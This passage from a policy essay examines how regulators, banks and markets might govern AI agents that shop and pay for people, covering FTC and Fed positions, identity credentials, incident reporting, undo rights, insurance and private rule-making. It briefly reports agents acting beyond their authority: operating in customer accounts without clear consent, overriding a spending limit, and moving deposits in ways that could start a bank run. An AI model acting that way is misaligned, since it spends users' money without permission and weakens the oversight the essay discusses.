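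Ferguson has been wary of blaming developers before. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan recalls that Ferguson dissented in 2024 when the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Ferguson argued that punishing the developer of a general tool for what its customers might do stretched the FTC's authority. The two positions are consistent if whoever gives an instruction is responsible for it, but they leave open what responsibility a developer has when its agent disobeys an instruction.

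The FTC may also find refunds harder to get. According to National Law Review's *FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson Signals Reduction in Administrative Litigation* (2026), Ferguson said in September that the agency would stop litigating consumer cases in its own administrative process because of a 2024 Supreme Court decision on the right to a jury. Since the court's 2021 ruling on refunds, an administrative order had been the usual first step toward compensation for deception that broke no specific rule. The FTC can still go straight to court over the $25 coffee subscription, because a specific law covers subscriptions. It might be able to get an order to stop the false countdown, but no refund unless the shop agreed to one.

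Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller is more concerned with making agent payments work. In a speech at the Sibos banking conference in September, he distinguished agents that only help people shop from agents that also buy and pay on their behalf. *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce* (Daly, 2026) reports that Waller saw trust as the biggest barrier to agents that pay, since a bank would have to establish that the agent has the buyer's authority to do so. He also asked who is liable for a wrong purchase, according to The Tribune's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026), and said fraud detection built around human habits may need recalibrating.

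Waller expects companies to do most of the work. In *Embracing New Technologies And Players In Payments*, Waller (2025) said the public sector should build payment platforms only rarely, to meet a specific need. In November 2026 he described the Fed as "a connector and convener" where market forces fall short, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Waller Says AI And Tokenization Could Reinforce Each Other’s Development*. The same day, he said the financial system was still far from being able to rely on agents for transactions, according to Reuters' *Waller, de la Fed : le système financier est encore loin de l'IA*.

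His colleague Michael Barr wants firmer controls. He said in Milan on 16 November that large banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts and couldn't tell whether the customers had agreed, though he gave no figures. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports that he called for strict authentication, technical limits and explicit verification of consent for each specific action. AP2 could meet that standard if a mandate signed in advance counts as consent. But if the customer has to approve every payment, Barr's proposal would rule out most of what Waller means by delegated shopping.

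Barr also warned that similar agents could all move their customers' deposits at the first sign of trouble and cause a bank run within minutes. Each agent might be acting sensibly for its own customer, so neither mandates nor refunds would prevent such a run.

Both governors can influence the banks the Fed supervises, but they can't decide who pays under Regulation E, because Congress gave most of the power to write that rule to another agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Trump administration has tried to shrink the Bureau.

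Like the FTC, the British CMA holds businesses responsible for their agents, but it has published guidance telling them so in advance and can fine them without going to court. The European Commission's proposal would go further by specifying how a shopping agent must ask for confirmation. Ferguson told senators in April that he opposed the EU AI Act's approach and didn't want the FTC to become an all-purpose AI regulator, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*. Waiting for harm before acting avoids rules that become outdated as agents change, but it leaves buyers with less protection against tricks that existing law doesn't clearly cover.

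### Identity, incident reports and undo buttons

Agents that meet on the open web or trade on a blockchain may have no operator overseeing them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents to identify them, shape their interactions and repair the damage they do.

The first of these is identity. A bank or government could check who a person is and issue a credential that links an agent to them. A seller would need the person's name only if a dispute arose. Sites and wallet providers would enforce the system by refusing agents without a credential, which works only if enough of them refuse. Criminals would also pay people to lend their identities, as they already do with bank accounts. An outside tester could also certify facts about the agent, such as that it enforces spending limits, but the certificate would mean little once the software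 was updated.

Identifying agents also makes incident reports more useful, because investigators can tell whether 500 complaints concern one agent or 500 different ones. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. Through a similar system, a developer could learn about the returned coffee machines that it currently sees as completed orders. Networks could make reporting a condition of registration, though a developer that feared lawsuits would still have a reason to leave things out.

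The ability to undo an agent's actions would help most in crypto markets. If large transfers had become final only after 24 hours, Lobstar Wilde's owner could have recovered the 52 million tokens. The code that controls the wallet or token could enforce the delay without a court. But a free right to undo trades would let people exploit their counterparties. Someone whose agent bought ether at $2,000 could claim a mistake if the price fell to $1,900 by the next day, and keep the ether if the price rose. The right would have to depend on evidence of an error, or cost enough to make this unprofitable.

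Insurance can pay for losses that nobody can undo. The law could require it for agents, as it does for cars, and wallet providers could refuse agents without a policy. But many agents run on the same model, so insurers could face claims on all of them at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 agents, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw will cost each of them $2,000. Claims would average $2 million a year, or $20 an agent, but in a bad year the insurer would owe $200 million. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI losses from business policies.

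### Designing a market for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomasev and colleagues consider building markets specifically for agents. They ask how far such a market should be sealed off from the human economy, so that a crash inside it can't easily spread. They also suggest giving every user's agent the same amount of a virtual currency to bid with, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

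If the currency had no value outside the market, a money pump would take three credits from the agent but no money from its principal. The principal could still lose something the credits would have bought, such as a place on a shared computer. The operator could enforce the rules by controlling who gets an account and whether anyone can exchange credits for money. It would have trouble stopping private deals, though. Players of online games have traded game money for real money for decades, even in games that ban it.

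Equal budgets don't make agents equally good at bargaining. In Project Deal, employees had equal budgets, but the stronger model still got better prices. Tomasev and colleagues recognise that better agents could win such advantages for their users. An operator could give everyone the same model, or use an auction that leaves little room for haggling, but either choice would give the operator a lot of control over the market. The proposal also needs automated monitoring, and someone would have to pay people to judge the difficult cases.

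### Foreign shops, missing owners and powerful incumbents

Suppose a German buyer's American agent buys from a shop outside the EU. German consumer law will usually apply if the shop targets German customers, but the buyer will struggle to collect on a judgment if the shop has no property that a German court can seize. A chargeback may work better, because the card network can take the money from the shop's bank. Public authorities can also cooperate across borders, but this is harder. The US SAFE WEB Act, which lets the FTC share evidence with foreign agencies, expires in September 2027 unless Congress extends it. The EU already requires many foreign products to have a responsible company inside the EU, and it could require the same of AI agents.

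An agent may also have no owner that anyone can find. A US court faced a similar problem with Ooki DAO, a crypto trading platform that its token holders ran by voting. The futures regulator sued it in 2022 and, with no company to notify, delivered the papers through the platform's help chat and online forum. The judge held that the group could be sued and, in 2023, after nobody came to defend it, ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. A judgment doesn't guarantee payment, so markets could require an ownerless agent to leave a deposit before trading, which would cover its victims' losses up to the amount deposited.

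Rules that protect buyers can also protect large companies from new rivals. Suppose certifying an agent costs $200,000 a year. A company with 10 million users would pay two cents per user, while one with 20,000 users would pay $10. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson is similarly suspicious of AI companies that ask for both safety regulation and exemptions from antitrust law. The cross-platform standards Waller suggests would help smaller merchants and payment providers only if they can afford to comply.

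Incumbents have captured a standards body before. In 1980 the US National Fire Protection Association was due to vote on whether to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law could apply to such conduct. Indian Head, which made the plastic pipe, won damages years after it had lost the sales.

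### Private rules under public supervision

The arguments for leaving the rules to companies are their speed and knowledge. A card network can change its dispute codes in months, while the EU's proposed law is still years away. Networks also work across borders and see losses as they happen. Supporters of public rules reply that buyers have no vote in a card network and often no real choice about using one. They also doubt that companies will discipline their own best customers.

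Nasdaq's history supports that doubt. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many large Nasdaq shares almost never used prices ending in odd eighths of a dollar. Avoiding them kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The dealers belonged to a private association that was supposed to police them, and in 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to do so.

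The association's successor, FINRA, is still private, but the SEC has to approve its rules and can overturn its penalties. This arrangement keeps the expertise and adds a route of appeal, but it slows enforcement somewhat. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A similar system for agent markets could let a network suspend an agent immediately but require an independent review before expelling it.

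Small disputes need a cheaper process than a regulator or a court can offer. In the UK, a customer whose bank rejects a complaint can take it free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which Parliament created and financial firms pay for. Its final decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it, and a customer who doesn't can still sue. An ombudsman with access to mandates and agent logs could check a $180 charge against a $100 limit in minutes. Its powers would have to cover the agent's provider as well as the bank, since the provider may have ignored the limit.
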